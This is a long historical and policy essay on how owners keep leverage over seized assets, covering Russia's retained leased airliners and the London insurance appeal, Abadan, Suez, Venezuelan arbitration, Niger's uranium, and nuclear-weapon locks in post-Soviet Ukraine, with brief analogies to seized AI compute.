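The billion dollars is not yet secure. Butcher refused the insurers permission to appeal, but the Court of Appeal granted it on all grounds after a hearing on 31 March 2026. According to *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026), by AerCap's lawyers Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the insurers argue that contingent cover was never meant for a case where the lessor loses the plane and the airline doesn't. They also argue that the planes may not have been a total loss if AerCap had a prospect of disposing of them at market value through a settlement. This second argument is clever, since Russia did later pay for many of the planes, but it would make an owner's insurance worth less whenever the seizer seems willing to pay something. The court ordered a five-day hearing and had not announced a date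 by mid-April.

The insurers have also been suing each other. Chubb and Fidelis had together paid the lessors AerCap and Merx about $340 million, and wanted the underwriters of the airlines' own policies to reimburse them. The ruling on those claims is *The Russian Aircraft Litigation* (Picken, 2026). Corry (2026) reports in *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London* that the court dismissed the claims in May and told the two insurers to proceed by subrogation, which means suing in the lessors' place.

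Another London trial, planned for autumn 2026, concerns the policies that the Russian airlines took out themselves. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* reports that the international reinsurers of those policies intended to argue that Russian law bars the lessors from claiming directly. Some defendants had earlier tried to send such disputes to Russian courts, but an English judge refused in 2024, partly because the lessors were very unlikely to get a fair trial there.

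Other lessors sued in Ireland and in several American states. Hausfeld's *Aviation disputes legal update on the Russian aircraft lessor policy claims* notes that the Irish High Court heard similar claims in 2024. The English ruling was the first full decision on the main questions. It doesn't bind Irish or American judges, but it helped both sides estimate what a settlement might be worth. Many insurers and lessors had settled before or during the London trial.

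Travel Extra's *Insurers win permission to appeal in London High Court aircraft leasing case* puts AerCap's legal costs at £81 million. The company's legal ownership of the aircraft has still paid off. The Currency's *From Russia with love* reports that its recoveries had reached $3 billion by mid-2026, more than it had first set aside for the loss, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AerCap more than recovered its aviation loss*. About a third of the recoveries would be in doubt if the insurers won their appeal outright.

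### Flying without the manufacturers

Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying Russian airlines with parts and technical help in the first days of March 2022. The EU banned maintenance and insurance as well as parts. These cutoffs tested support dependence, an asset's need for parts, repairs, updates or experts that only its supplier or a few others can provide. Modern airliners depend heavily on such support. Brakes and tires wear out, engines need overhauls in specialist workshops, and the navigation system needs a new database every 28 days. But no manufacturer can stop a plane in flight or on the runway by refusing to help, and a plane with an overdue repair can usually still take off if somebody is willing to fly it.

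Putin doubted how long Russia could keep using the planes it had seized. In September 2022 he asked, "how long will we fly on them still - one year, two, three?" The government had been more optimistic in its plan that June, when it expected at least 70% of the foreign fleet to remain in operation until the end of 2025.

Airlines kept some planes flying with parts taken from others. Reuters reported in August 2022 that Aeroflot was dismantling a nearly new Airbus A350 and a Russian-built Superjet. Airlines also bought parts through intermediaries in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and China. A year later, Reuters used customs records to trace at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts that had reached Russian airlines this way. The sanctions made parts slower to get and more expensive, and left the airlines to judge for themselves whether a part from an unfamiliar dealer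 was genuine.

In June 2025, most of the planes in the insurance case were still in Russia and carrying passengers, according to 4 Pump Court (2025), a group of London barristers. A year later, 130 of the 673 planes at eleven airlines, which together carry more than 90% of Russia's passengers, were out of action, according to HNonline's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026), a Slovak report of figures from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) attributes the unusually high numbers of grounded planes at several airlines to trouble getting parts and maintenance.

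So about 19% of the planes were grounded. Some planes are always in the workshop, and Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) describes nearly a fifth as double the normal rate. If that's right, the manufacturers' withdrawal had grounded roughly 65 extra planes across the eleven airlines after four years. This is a real loss, but far from the collapse one might have expected.

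The figures may make the fleet look somewhat better than it is. They cover Russian-built planes and planes that Russian companies owned all along, as well as the seized ones. A jet that an airline has stripped completely may no longer be counted. An available plane may also fly fewer hours than it used to.

The effect on safety is harder to measure. In September 2023 a Ural Airlines Airbus A320 landed in a Siberian wheat field after part of its hydraulic system failed and it ran short of fuel. Everyone on board survived. The landing alone is weak evidence about the effect of sanctions, because hydraulic systems fail in well-supplied countries too and the crew's decisions about fuel also mattered. Airlines may also have avoided accidents by grounding planes they had doubts about, which left fewer planes in service.

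Russia also had to spend money to get use out of the planes it kept. In 2022 the government gave the aviation sector about 174 billion roubles. Savelyev said it paid airlines according to the distance they carried passengers, because an airline given the money unconditionally might have parked or sold its planes. Airlines carried 95 million passengers that year, down from 111 million in 2021. Savelyev attributed the drop to airports closed because of the war, a cause at least partly unrelated to the planes.

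Russia has found it harder to replace the planes than to keep them. The June 2022 plan acknowledged that Russian-made aircraft could not quickly fill the gap. The government still has high hopes for its new airliner, the MC-21, but Roslyakov (2026), in *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline*, says it is not a complete solution. In October 2026 Euronews reported that Moscow had asked Vietnam to lend it planes with crews and maintenance. Vietnam's suitable planes are Boeings and Airbuses, so its airlines would risk sanctions if they agreed.

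Russia needs its airlines every year, and after four years it has begun to feel the loss of the manufacturers' support. Someone who seized a machine and needed it for only six months would hardly have noticed the loss. But planes are built to fly for decades with regular repairs, and Russia could smuggle used parts from a large world market. An asset that has only one supplier, or that stops working without frequent updates, could be much harder to keep running.

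### Why Russia paid for planes it already had

Russia later bought many of the planes it had taken. In 2023 Savelyev told legislators that the government had set aside about 300 billion roubles for purchases from foreign lessors. The settlements with AerCap and Dubai Aerospace in the second half of that year totalled $1.42 billion. Meduza reports that by 2025 the airlines had settled claims on 204 of the 407 planes that remained.

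No one was going to retrieve the planes from inside Russia, so the lessors' bargaining power depended on what could happen to them abroad. Foreign courts can order a plane detained once it leaves Russia, and Savelyev complained that detentions had occurred even in friendly countries such as Turkey, Azerbaijan and Armenia. In March 2022 he told legislators that Russia now flew abroad only with Russian planes or planes that had been on its register from the start. He expected the rest to fly at most to friendly countries. A settlement removes the former owner's claim, so the airline can presumably use the plane on foreign routes again, at least where sanctions and airspace bans allow. Savelyev and Putin also both spoke of being ready to pay, perhaps because they thought Russia would want to lease planes again.

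The price was probably lower than it would have been in an open sale, because a lessor had to either sell to the Russian side or wait for a court to rule on the insurance while the plane aged. AerCap received $28 million for two planes in early 2026, or $14 million each. The average insured value in the London case was about $31 million, though these two planes may have been older or smaller than average, and they had aged four years.

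A lessor owns a plane only for the rent, so money is a tolerable substitute for it. AerCap could also collect from insurers that had no part in the seizure. But the $3 billion did not let AerCap control where its planes flew or whom they carried.

Legal title did not get the planes back either. Apart from the two idle S7 jets, almost all the planes that owners are known to have recovered were outside Russia at the time or left in the days before the export ban. In November 2026 the transport ministry proposed extending, until the end of 2028, the rules that let airlines keep the leased planes. Claims on about 200 of the planes are still unsettled, according to Meduza's figures.

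## Nationalized oil fields and the Suez Canal

A lessor could recover a plane that was abroad, but a refinery or a canal never leaves the host state. Its foreign owner can still withdraw the staff and try to deter customers. The British did both in Iran in 1951, and oil production collapsed. Foreign pilots walked out at Suez in 1956, but two years later the canal was carrying more ships than before.

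### Abadan, 1951

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later renamed BP, had a concession to produce oil in southern Iran that was due to run until 1993. The British government owned most of its shares. The company ran the largest refinery in the world at Abadan, near the Persian Gulf. In December 1950 Saudi Arabia won half the profits from the American companies producing its oil, and Anglo-Iranian was slow to offer Iran as much. Iran's parliament voted to nationalize the industry in March 1951, and a new prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, began taking it over that spring.

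Exports stopped first. In June, Iranian officials told tanker captains to sign receipts acknowledging that the oil was Iran's, and the company withdrew its tankers rather than accept this. The storage tanks filled up, and the refinery shut down by the end of July. The last few hundred British staff did not leave Abadan until early October, so a lack of engineers can't have caused the shutdown.

The boycott held because a handful of American and European firms controlled most of the oil trade outside the communist countries and had concessions of their own to protect. They soon replaced the missing oil with supplies from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone else who bought from Iran. In 1952 British forces diverted a small tanker, the *Rose Mary*, to the British colony of Aden, where a court ruled that its cargo still belonged to the company. Courts in Italy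 and Japan refused to help the company in similar cases, but Iran still sold very little oil. Its production fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to under 30,000 in 1952.

Iranian engineers kept part of the refinery going to supply the home market. They never had enough customers to try running all of it, so it is hard to know whether they could have.

International law helped neither side much. In July 1951 the International Court of Justice issued an interim order allowing the company to keep operating, but Iran rejected it. A year later the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute.

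In August 1953 Mossadegh's opponents overthrew him with the help of American and British intelligence. Under the settlement of 1954, a consortium of foreign companies ran the oil fields and the refinery, sold the oil, and split the profits equally with Iran. Anglo-Iranian had 40% of the consortium, five American companies together had 40%, Shell had 14% and a French company had 6%. Iran also agreed to pay Anglo-Iranian £25 million over ten years. Production passed its 1950 level in 1957. Iran kept legal title to the fields and the refinery and got a better share of the money than before, but foreign companies again decided how much oil to pump and who got it.

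### Suez, 1956

President Nasser of Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company on 26 July 1956. The company had its headquarters in Paris, the British government held 44% of its shares, and its concession had 12 years left to run. Nasser complained that Egypt had received only $3 million of the $100 million the company took in during 1955.

Each ship needs a pilot who knows the channel. The company employed about 200 pilots, most of them foreign, and in mid-September well over half of them left together. Britain and France arranged for extra ships to arrive at the same time, hoping to jam the canal. The remaining pilots worked long shifts, and Egypt hired replacements from Greece, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and elsewhere. Ships kept passing at close to the usual rate of about 40 a day. Many British and French shipowners kept paying their tolls to the old company for a time, but Egypt let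 their ships through.

The canal stayed open until the start of November 1956, when Egypt sank ships in the channel after Israel, Britain and France had attacked. Salvage crews did not finish clearing it until April 1957. An army that wants a working canal has to capture it before whoever holds it can block it, and blocking it takes very little time. In 1958 Egypt agreed to pay the company's shareholders about $81 million, and they kept its assets outside Egypt.

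### Skills and customers

| | Abadan | Suez |
|---|---|---|
| Work of the foreign staff | Running a refinery, with sales through the company's own network | Guiding ships through a channel |
| Alternative for customers | Oil from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia or Iraq | A much longer voyage around Africa |
| Activity before the seizure | About 660,000 barrels a day (1950) | 14,666 ships (1955) |
| Activity afterward | Under 30,000 barrels a day (1952) | 17,842 ships (1958) |

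The canal pilots were much easier to replace than they or the company had expected, because an experienced ship's officer could learn the canal in weeks and many countries had officers to spare. Refinery engineers were scarcer, and Iran had little success hiring them elsewhere in Europe.

Customers probably mattered more than skills, though, since the Abadan refinery stopped while its engineers were still in town. Iran had to get its oil to buyers who could easily do without it, while Egypt only had to wait for ships to arrive. The voyage from the Persian Gulf to London is about 6,500 nautical miles through the canal and 11,000 around Africa, so boycotting the canal would have cost shipowners a great deal every week.

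A government that seized compute to run AI models for its own army or scientists would not need customers, so it could ignore a boycott of the output. The owner would have to rely on withholding skills, parts or keys instead.

### The obsolescing bargain

Iran and Egypt both overturned deals that earlier rulers had granted when they needed foreign money. The economist Raymond Vernon described the general pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the obsolescing bargain. Before a company invests, it can choose among countries, and a host may have to offer generous terms because nobody knows yet whether the mine or oil field will be profitable. Once the company has invested, it can't move the mine elsewhere. The risk has passed, and local people have learned much of the work. The original terms start to look too generous, and the host demands better ones.

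If he was right, governments should gain control more often than seizures alone would show, since a company that expects a seizure will often give in first. In 2007, Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, ordered foreign companies to hand over majority control of their projects in the Orinoco oil belt. Chevron, Total, Statoil and BP accepted smaller stakes, concessions that a count of expropriations would miss. Only ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused, and Venezuela took over their projects.

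The best-known count is by the political scientist Stephen Kobrin. In *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs* (1980), he found 511 acts between 1960 and 1976 in which 76 developing countries forced 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership, perhaps one in twenty of the foreign firms there. A few revolutionary governments took nearly everything, but most picked particular firms or industries, with mines, oil, banks and utilities at greater risk than factories. Seizures peaked in the mid-1970s and then dropped sharply. Kobrin later argued that governments had become better at controlling foreign firms through taxes and regulation, and no longer needed to own them. Many of the most tempting oil fields and mines had also changed hands by then.

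Kobrin also tested Vernon's idea on American-owned factories, in a study published in 1987, and found that the owners' bargaining power did not decline in the same way as the factories aged. A factory that depends on new designs and components from its parent company loses much of its value if the parent stops sending them. Vernon had expected something like this. An owner can therefore keep its bargaining power long after a factory is built if the factory still depends on its support, which is also relevant to data centers.

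Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin found in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011) that, from 1960 to 2006, governments were more likely to nationalize oil when prices were high and when political institutions were weak. The result held when they compared each country with itself over time, so fixed differences between countries don't explain it. A contract signed when oil is cheap tends to leave the company with most of the gain when oil becomes expensive. Where institutions are weak, fewer people can stop a president who wants that gain now. In their model, governments sometimes seize oil fields even though a state company runs them less efficiently.

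### The host's choice as an inequality

A simple calculation shows the owner's options. Suppose the host earns c each year under the deal and would earn s each year after a seizure. It values next year's money at a fraction d of this year's, with d between 0 and 1. A seizure also costs it a one-time penalty K, which might include compensation, sanctions and lost investment.

If the host keeps the deal, the value of all its future income is

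c + cd + cd² + … = c/(1 − d).

If it seizes the asset, it gets s/(1 − d) − K. Seizure therefore pays if

(s − c)/(1 − d) > K.

Suppose an oil field pays the host $100 million a year under the deal and would pay $160 million a year after a seizure, with d = 0.9 and K = $500 million. The left side is $60 million divided by 0.1, or $600 million. This is more than the penalty, so the host gains $100 million by seizing the field.

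An owner who foresees this can try to increase K or give the host more under the deal. If c rose to $115 million, the left side would fall to $450 million and the host would do better to leave the field alone. The owner can also make the asset less useful to a seizer by controlling its customers or its support. At Abadan, s fell far below c for two years, so the left side was negative and the seizure would have lost Iran money even with no penalty.

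Impatience makes immediate penalties more effective and long-delayed ones less effective. A government that expects to fall soon might have d = 0.5. The left side is then only $120 million, so an immediate penalty of $500 million would easily deter it. But a penalty that arrives after 12 years shrinks by d¹², so $500 million counts as about $141 million today for the patient government and about $120,000 for the impatient one. Losing staff and customers at once can therefore restrain an impatient government, but a lawsuit that takes years has little effect.

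The formula assumes a constant yearly income that lasts forever, so it would be a poor fit for an asset that loses value quickly. It did not quite fit Suez either, because the concession was due to end in 1968 and Nasser gained only 12 years of tolls by seizing the canal. With d = 0.9, those 12 years account for 72% of the value of an endless stream of tolls.

Iranians who supported Mossadegh would also have objected to measuring the outcome in money. Many of them wanted the British out and would have accepted a lower income to achieve that. One can add the value of independence to s, but no owner can reliably estimate that value in advance, and boycotts may well increase it.

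### What arbitration adds

Investment treaties let a company bring a claim against the host state before private arbitrators instead of in the host's courts. Many cases go to the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). Its member states have promised to enforce the money awards of ICSID tribunals like final judgments of their own courts. That promise covers only money, so foreign courts don't have to order the return of an oil field. States also keep their usual immunity for embassies, warships and most other government property, so a company that wins usually has to collect from the state's commercial assets.

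Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007. The company had held them through Dutch subsidiaries, so it could bring a claim under a treaty between the Netherlands and Venezuela. (Bostrom's suggestion that holding companies abroad own part of an AI company rests on the same idea.) In March 2019 an ICSID tribunal awarded ConocoPhillips $8.7 billion, later corrected to $8.5 billion plus interest, and in January 2025 Venezuela failed to get the award annulled.

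The company has collected less than a tenth of that sum, and under a different award. In 2018 arbitrators in a contract case ordered Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, to pay about $2 billion. ConocoPhillips then got court orders against PDVSA's oil and terminals on several Caribbean islands, which disrupted Venezuela's exports. Within months PDVSA agreed to pay in installments, and it paid somewhat less than $800 million before stopping.

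The largest asset at stake is Citgo, an American refining company that PDVSA owned. A US court ordered its sale to pay creditors, including ConocoPhillips. *Paul Singer's Elliott positioned to win Venezuela's forced sale of Citgo Petroleum* (Blum, 2026) reported in January 2026 that Amber Energy, backed by the investment firm Elliott, was poised to complete the purchase. The bid of about $5.9 billion was far less than the creditors' total claims. American judges still enforce arbitration awards against Venezuela, though not always unanimously. Law360's *Split DC Circ. Backs Venezuela's $108M Arbitration Order* describes a divided appeals court upholding one for a Barbadian oil investor.

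Arbitration gives the owner of a seized oil field a debt that it can pursue around the world for decades. How much K this creates depends mainly on what the host keeps abroad. Venezuela had refineries in the United States and terminals in the Caribbean. A host without such assets could ignore an award for much longer. Even so, the award against Venezuela came almost 12 years after the seizure, long after Chávez had died.

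### Niger's unsold uranium

In a newer case, a tribunal tried to control the material itself. The French company Orano owned 63.4% of Somaïr, which mined uranium at Arlit in northern Niger, and a Nigerien state company owned the rest. After soldiers took power in Niger in July 2023, a bloc of West African states threatened to intervene, with French support, and the new rulers have kept the border with Benin closed ever since. Survie's *À qui profitera l'uranium du Niger ?* (2026) explains that this cut the mine off from the port it had used. Orano could not export, and it suspended production at the end of October 2024. By December it had lost operational control.

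Niger nationalized Somaïr on 19 June 2025, without compensation according to Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025*. The government's case resembles Nasser's. *Uranium du Niger* (Hessoun, 2026) reports the government's calculation that Orano received 86% of the mine's revenue between 1971 and 2024 and Niger received 9.2%. If those figures are roughly right, c was small, so the temptation to nationalize the mine was large.

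Orano had begun arbitration at ICSID in January 2025. On 23 September the tribunal ordered Niger not to sell or transfer the uranium it was withholding, or help anyone else transfer it. Orano's *The ICSID Arbitral Tribunal Opposes the Sale by the State of Niger* adds that the tribunal also asked Niger to release the company's local representative, whom it had detained in May. Orano said 1,500 tonnes of uranium were stockpiled at the mine, according to TRT Afrika's *France's Orano says 1,500 tonnes of uranium stockpiled at Niger site* (2025).

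Two months later a convoy carried about 1,000 tonnes away. Orano learned of this from news reports and had no official information about the quantity or destination (Orano, 2025). The trucks were heading for the port of Lomé in Togo but got no farther than Niger's capital, Niamey. *Uranium du Niger* (Noude, 2026) reports that the uranium was first stored near an air base at the city's airport. In January 2026 an armed group attacked near the airport, and the cargo has since been moved to parts of the site that officials consider safer.

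The uranium left the mine despite the tribunal's order, but the order may have deterred buyers. According to Hessoun, Niger had exported no uranium between the nationalization and the end of May 2026. The mining minister, Ousmane Abarchi, complained of near-harassment through the courts and acknowledged that the litigation was blocking sales. Orano had reserved the right to bring criminal proceedings against third parties who took the uranium, a threat that matters to any company with offices or bank accounts in Europe.

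It's difficult to tell how much of this the order caused. Niger has no coast, and it had lost reliable access to the ports of Benin and Togo. The closed border had blocked the mine's exports since the 2023 coup, about two years before the tribunal ruled, so even a buyer who didn't fear French legal action would have needed a way to get the cargo out.

Several buyers have reportedly shown interest. Noude mentions a Romanian company that wanted a third of the stock at the airport, talks with Iran about exchanging uranium for electricity generators, and a report in *Le Monde* of a deal with Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, for about 1,000 tonnes. On 1 October 2026 Abarchi met representatives of two Rosatom companies in Niamey. Amoussou (2026), in *Uranium*, describes the uranium as on offer and mentions no completed sale. A week later Survie still described the stock as blocked in the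 country. Estimates of the convoy's value run from €230 million to €380 million. The upper figure may be too high, since Hessoun estimates Niger's whole stock at more than 1,800 tonnes, worth about $380 million.

In February 2026 Niger's ruler, General Tiani, offered to return about 95 tonnes as Orano's share, though 63.4% of the 1,500 tonnes Orano had counted would be about 950. Orano still saw the offer as a possible opening for negotiations. In May Niger tightened its legal hold on the mine by cancelling the 1968 concession and creating a state company to replace Somaïr. World Nuclear News' *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company* (2026) reports that the new company received the mining permit in August.

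Another foreign owner got most of its project back. In 2024 Niger withdrew the mining rights of the Canadian company GoviEx at Madaouela, a large undeveloped uranium deposit. GoviEx began arbitration, suspended it to negotiate, and merged into a new company, Atomic Eagle. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Eagle reaches agreement on Niger uranium project*, Atomic Eagle will hold 60% and run the mine, and Niger will hold 40%. The company agreed to pay $10 million in two installments and drop the arbitration. Niger can requisition up to half the output in some circumstances.

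This is roughly what Vernon would have predicted, because Arlit was a working mine that foreigners had already paid for, whereas Madaouela was worth little until somebody spent a lot of money on it. But Niger also took the undeveloped Imouraren deposit from Orano in 2024 and has not given it back, so hostility to France probably explains part of the difference.

The seizures have not deterred all other investors either. Mining Weekly's *US seals big uranium investment in Niger, two years after troops left* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US government approved up to $414 million in financing for another Canadian company's uranium project in Niger, two years after Niger expelled American troops. For a host with good deposits, the reputational part of K may be small, particularly if it seizes from one owner whose rivals are glad to take its place.

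## Locked nuclear weapons on foreign soil

Unlike the leased planes and the Abadan refinery, some nuclear weapons have locks. They will not work without a code, which can be kept in another country. Engineers designed these locks in case the wrong people got hold of a weapon, so they are the closest precedent for a technical control meant to keep working after the owner loses possession. Their hardest test came in 1991, when the Soviet Union's collapse left Ukraine with well over a thousand long-range nuclear warheads that only Moscow could fire.

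### Why Kennedy ordered the locks

In the late 1950s the United States began placing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. The ally owned the aircraft or missile, and American soldiers kept custody of the warhead. This custody was sometimes weak. Early in 1960 a US congressional group touring the sites saw armed planes in Germany and Turkey with a local pilot in the cockpit and a single young American sentry on the runway. The sentry at the German base said he would shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave without permission, but Harold Agnew, a physicist traveling with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

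Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that collects declassified records, show that congressional staff were particularly worried about Turkey, where they feared the leaders of an army coup might seize poorly protected weapons. The staff had heard that during the Turkish coup of 1960 NATO's supreme commander, Lauris Norstad, twice almost ordered all the weapons out, though Norstad denied it.

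In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, which became known as permissive action links, for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those held by American units (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). In a memo accompanying the order, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, put the cost at about $23 million and expected the work to finish in August 1964.

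Wiesner listed four things a lock might achieve, from easiest to hardest. It might stop a single deranged person, or satisfy the legal and political requirement that the United States control the weapons. It might stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or a battle. Finally, it might make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it.

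Wiesner wrote that this last aim "cannot be fully achieved" until engineers developed a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. The equipment available in 1962 was much simpler. Most bombs and longer-range warheads would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number, and some older bombs would get a mechanical combination lock for the time being. He thought this would "deter" unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. He did not claim that it would stop a foreign government with captured weapons, engineers and plenty of time, and the declassified text does not estimate how long such a government would need.

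The protection also depended on who held the code. Any level of command could hold it, and headquarters could release it in an emergency to the American officer with the weapons. The weapons would then be as ready for use as before, but anyone who captured the officer might also get the code.

A seizer can defeat a lock by finding the code or bypassing the mechanism. Designers can counter guessing by limiting wrong tries. Bypassing the mechanism is harder to prevent, as it is with licenses checked inside AI chips. Later American designs put the lock deep inside the weapon and made tampering disable the weapon, so that only the factory could make it work again. A seizer would then have no working bomb, but would still have the nuclear material, which a country with its own weapons experts might eventually use.

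### The arsenal Ukraine inherited

The Soviet Union left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. NTI, a nuclear security organization, counts about 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads and 2,650 to 4,200 tactical (battlefield) weapons in Ukraine in 1991. This was the world's third-largest arsenal. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, halted shipments of the tactical weapons to Russia for about two months in spring 1992, but all of them had gone there by early May.

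The strategic weapons, which stayed longer, were of three main kinds, and the differences between them would have mattered a great deal to a government trying to use them. The details below come mostly from *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) and *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017), a study of Ukrainian and American archives.

| | SS-19 missiles | SS-24 missiles | Cruise missiles for bombers |
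|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 130, with 780 warheads | 46, with 460 warheads | Roughly 600 to 1,070, for 44 bombers |
| Locks | Coded, largely Ukrainian-made | Coded, Russian-made | Coded, but weaker |
| Upkeep | Built in Russia, with toxic liquid fuel; due to expire in 1998 | Built in Ukraine, with solid fuel | Warheads stored about a mile from the airstrips |
| Aiming at Russia | Could reach Moscow | Could not hit targets closer than 2,000 to 2,700 km | Target and guidance data removed |

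Published counts of the cruise missiles range from 588 to more than 1,000, according to Budjeryn (2022) in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*.

Ukraine could easily maintain the SS-24, but that missile could not hit European Russia, the only place Ukraine had much reason to threaten. The SS-19 could hit Moscow, but Ukraine could not properly maintain it. The warheads on both missiles needed Russian maintenance. The Russian negotiator Yuri Dubinin wrote in *Russia in Global Affairs* that emergency maintenance had to take place at the manufacturer's site. Russia also relied on a Ukrainian factory to service some of its own largest missiles.

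### Ukrainian soldiers and Russian codes

In December 1991 the new states agreed that the Russian president would decide on any nuclear strike together with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. A special telephone line connected them. But Moscow kept the codes, so the agreement worked only if the Russian president chose to call the others. A month later Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, told the French foreign minister that Boris Yeltsin had issued a secret decree allowing himself to skip the consultation in an emergency.

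The three leaders asked for their own keys, and Russia refused. The joint military command that was supposed to control the weapons ended in June 1993. Russia's defense minister, Pavel Grachev, explained that a commonwealth of states was not a state and could have no right to control nuclear weapons.

Launch crews could not fire a missile without unblocking codes from the top of the Russian command, where the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff each had a briefcase for sending their part of the authorization. The system locked out any crew that entered the codes wrongly three times.

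Ukraine was also gradually taking over the missile crews. Kravchuk claimed "administrative" control of the strategic forces in April 1992, and a year later Ukraine took the missile troops into its own army. It paid them, and many swore allegiance to it, as did the commander of the missile army in January 1994. Russia kept operational control, so it could still order a launch and Ukraine could not.

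Ukraine could probably have blocked a launch. De Andreis and Calogero point out that someone could have parked a truck on a silo. Kravchuk wanted something more dependable, because another country might retaliate against Ukraine for a strike that Russia had ordered. But in April 1992 the head of the Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems told him that nobody could add a "blocking button" without Russian consent. Kravchuk settled for exchanging codes with the missile army's commander, which involved no device that could stop a missile. If Moscow had ordered a launch, Kravchuk would have had to rely on the commander to call him first.

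### How long Ukraine would have needed

Nobody knows how long the locks would have lasted, because Ukraine apparently never made a serious attempt to break them. Sinovets and Budjeryn mention reports that Russian officers and the CIA detected some interference with the control system in 1993, but these reports are hard to separate from Russian efforts to raise the alarm. Ukraine's former chief of the general staff said he had never received an order to work out how to take control.

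Outside estimates ranged from a few months to a year and a half. The shortest came from Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, who wrote in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (1993) that Ukraine might quickly get around the locks and have missiles aimed at Moscow "within several months" if Russia did nothing to stop it. Senior Russian officers told TIME that breaking the codes would take six months to a year. Sinovets and Budjeryn put the published range at 6 to 18 months, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) attributes an estimate of 12 to 18 months to Western analysts.

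Some of these sources had reasons to prefer one answer. Russian officers wanted the West to pressure Ukraine, so a short estimate suited them. Euromaidan Press argues that the West pushed Ukraine into giving up something valuable, and that argument is weaker if Ukraine could never have used the weapons, because they would then have had little military value.

The experts also disagreed about what Ukraine would have to do after opening the locks. Blair thought the only other major hurdle was programming new targets. De Andreis and Calogero thought this was probably impossible for the long-range missiles, because Ukraine lacked access to the satellite measurements needed to aim them. They thought a suspicious observer could at most imagine Ukraine turning some of the warheads into bombs to drop from aircraft, which would have been an indirect approach because Ukraine already had most of what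 it needed to build such bombs itself. Blair later described the locks on the cruise missiles as "just gimmicks designed to buy time", but those missiles had also lost their guidance data.

Keeping the weapons working would have taken much longer than unlocking them. In 1993 Ukraine's space agency concluded that for about $3 billion Ukraine could build a uranium enrichment plant, a warhead factory, and a new control and guidance system for the SS-24s. *Denuclearization Again?* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018) reports that enrichment alone would have taken five to seven years. The foreign ministry expected the existing warheads to expire within five to ten years, after which Ukraine would have to spend $400 million to $500 million a year reprocessing the material in them. So even if Ukraine had opened every lock in 1993, it would have needed its own nuclear industry by about the end of the decade.

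### What ended the standoff

The United States insisted from the start that only one nuclear state should emerge from the Soviet Union, and it made disarmament a condition of recognizing the other successor states. Ukraine at first agreed to be free of nuclear weapons by the end of 1994. As it quarreled with Russia over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, it began to claim it owned the weapons and should be paid for them. In November 1993 its parliament ratified START, the treaty reducing American and Soviet strategic weapons, but offered to give up only 36% of the missiles and 42% of the warheads for the time being.

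On 14 January 1994, the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Ukraine would get about $1 billion for the uranium in the strategic warheads, mostly as fuel for its nuclear power stations. Ukraine insisted on receiving the fuel at the same pace as it sent warheads to Russia, so neither side had to trust the other for long. By autumn, Ukraine had sent 360 warheads in four trainloads, well over the 200 it had promised for the first ten months. Russia had delivered 100 tonnes of fuel, for which the United States advanced Russia $60 million.

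In March 1994 the United States doubled its aid to $700 million, half for economic reform and half for disarmament. In July the seven largest industrial democracies promised Ukraine $4 billion. De Andreis and Calogero partly credit a change in American tactics. Washington had refused to give aid before Ukraine disarmed, which hardened opinion there, and in late 1993 it started to offer the aid first.

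Ukraine also wanted protection from Russia. In Budapest in December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia signed assurances that they would respect Ukraine's borders and not attack it. These assurances added little to what the three countries had already promised in other treaties. The last strategic warheads left Ukraine in 1996, and Russia broke the assurances when it annexed Crimea in 2014.

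Keeping the weapons would have been expensive and dangerous. Ukraine's economy was shrinking, and nuclear power stations that ran on Russian fuel provided about 30% of its energy. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia threatened to cut off oil and gas as well, and that the United States threatened Ukraine with isolation. Blair warned that if Ukraine tried to take full control of the missiles, Russia might resist with military force.

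### How much the locks contributed

Budjeryn and Sinovets argue that Ukraine lacked the desire for a nuclear deterrent, not the technology. Most of its leaders wanted money, security promises and a good reputation in the West, and hardly any spoke of using the weapons to deter Russia. The tactical weapons are good evidence for this view. According to a Russian source whom De Andreis and Calogero cite, older tactical warheads had unreliable mechanical locks or none. Ukraine had these on its territory in early 1992, during its dispute with Moscow, and still let them go. Kyiv may not have had much choice, though, since special troops loyal to the central command normally guarded stored warheads.

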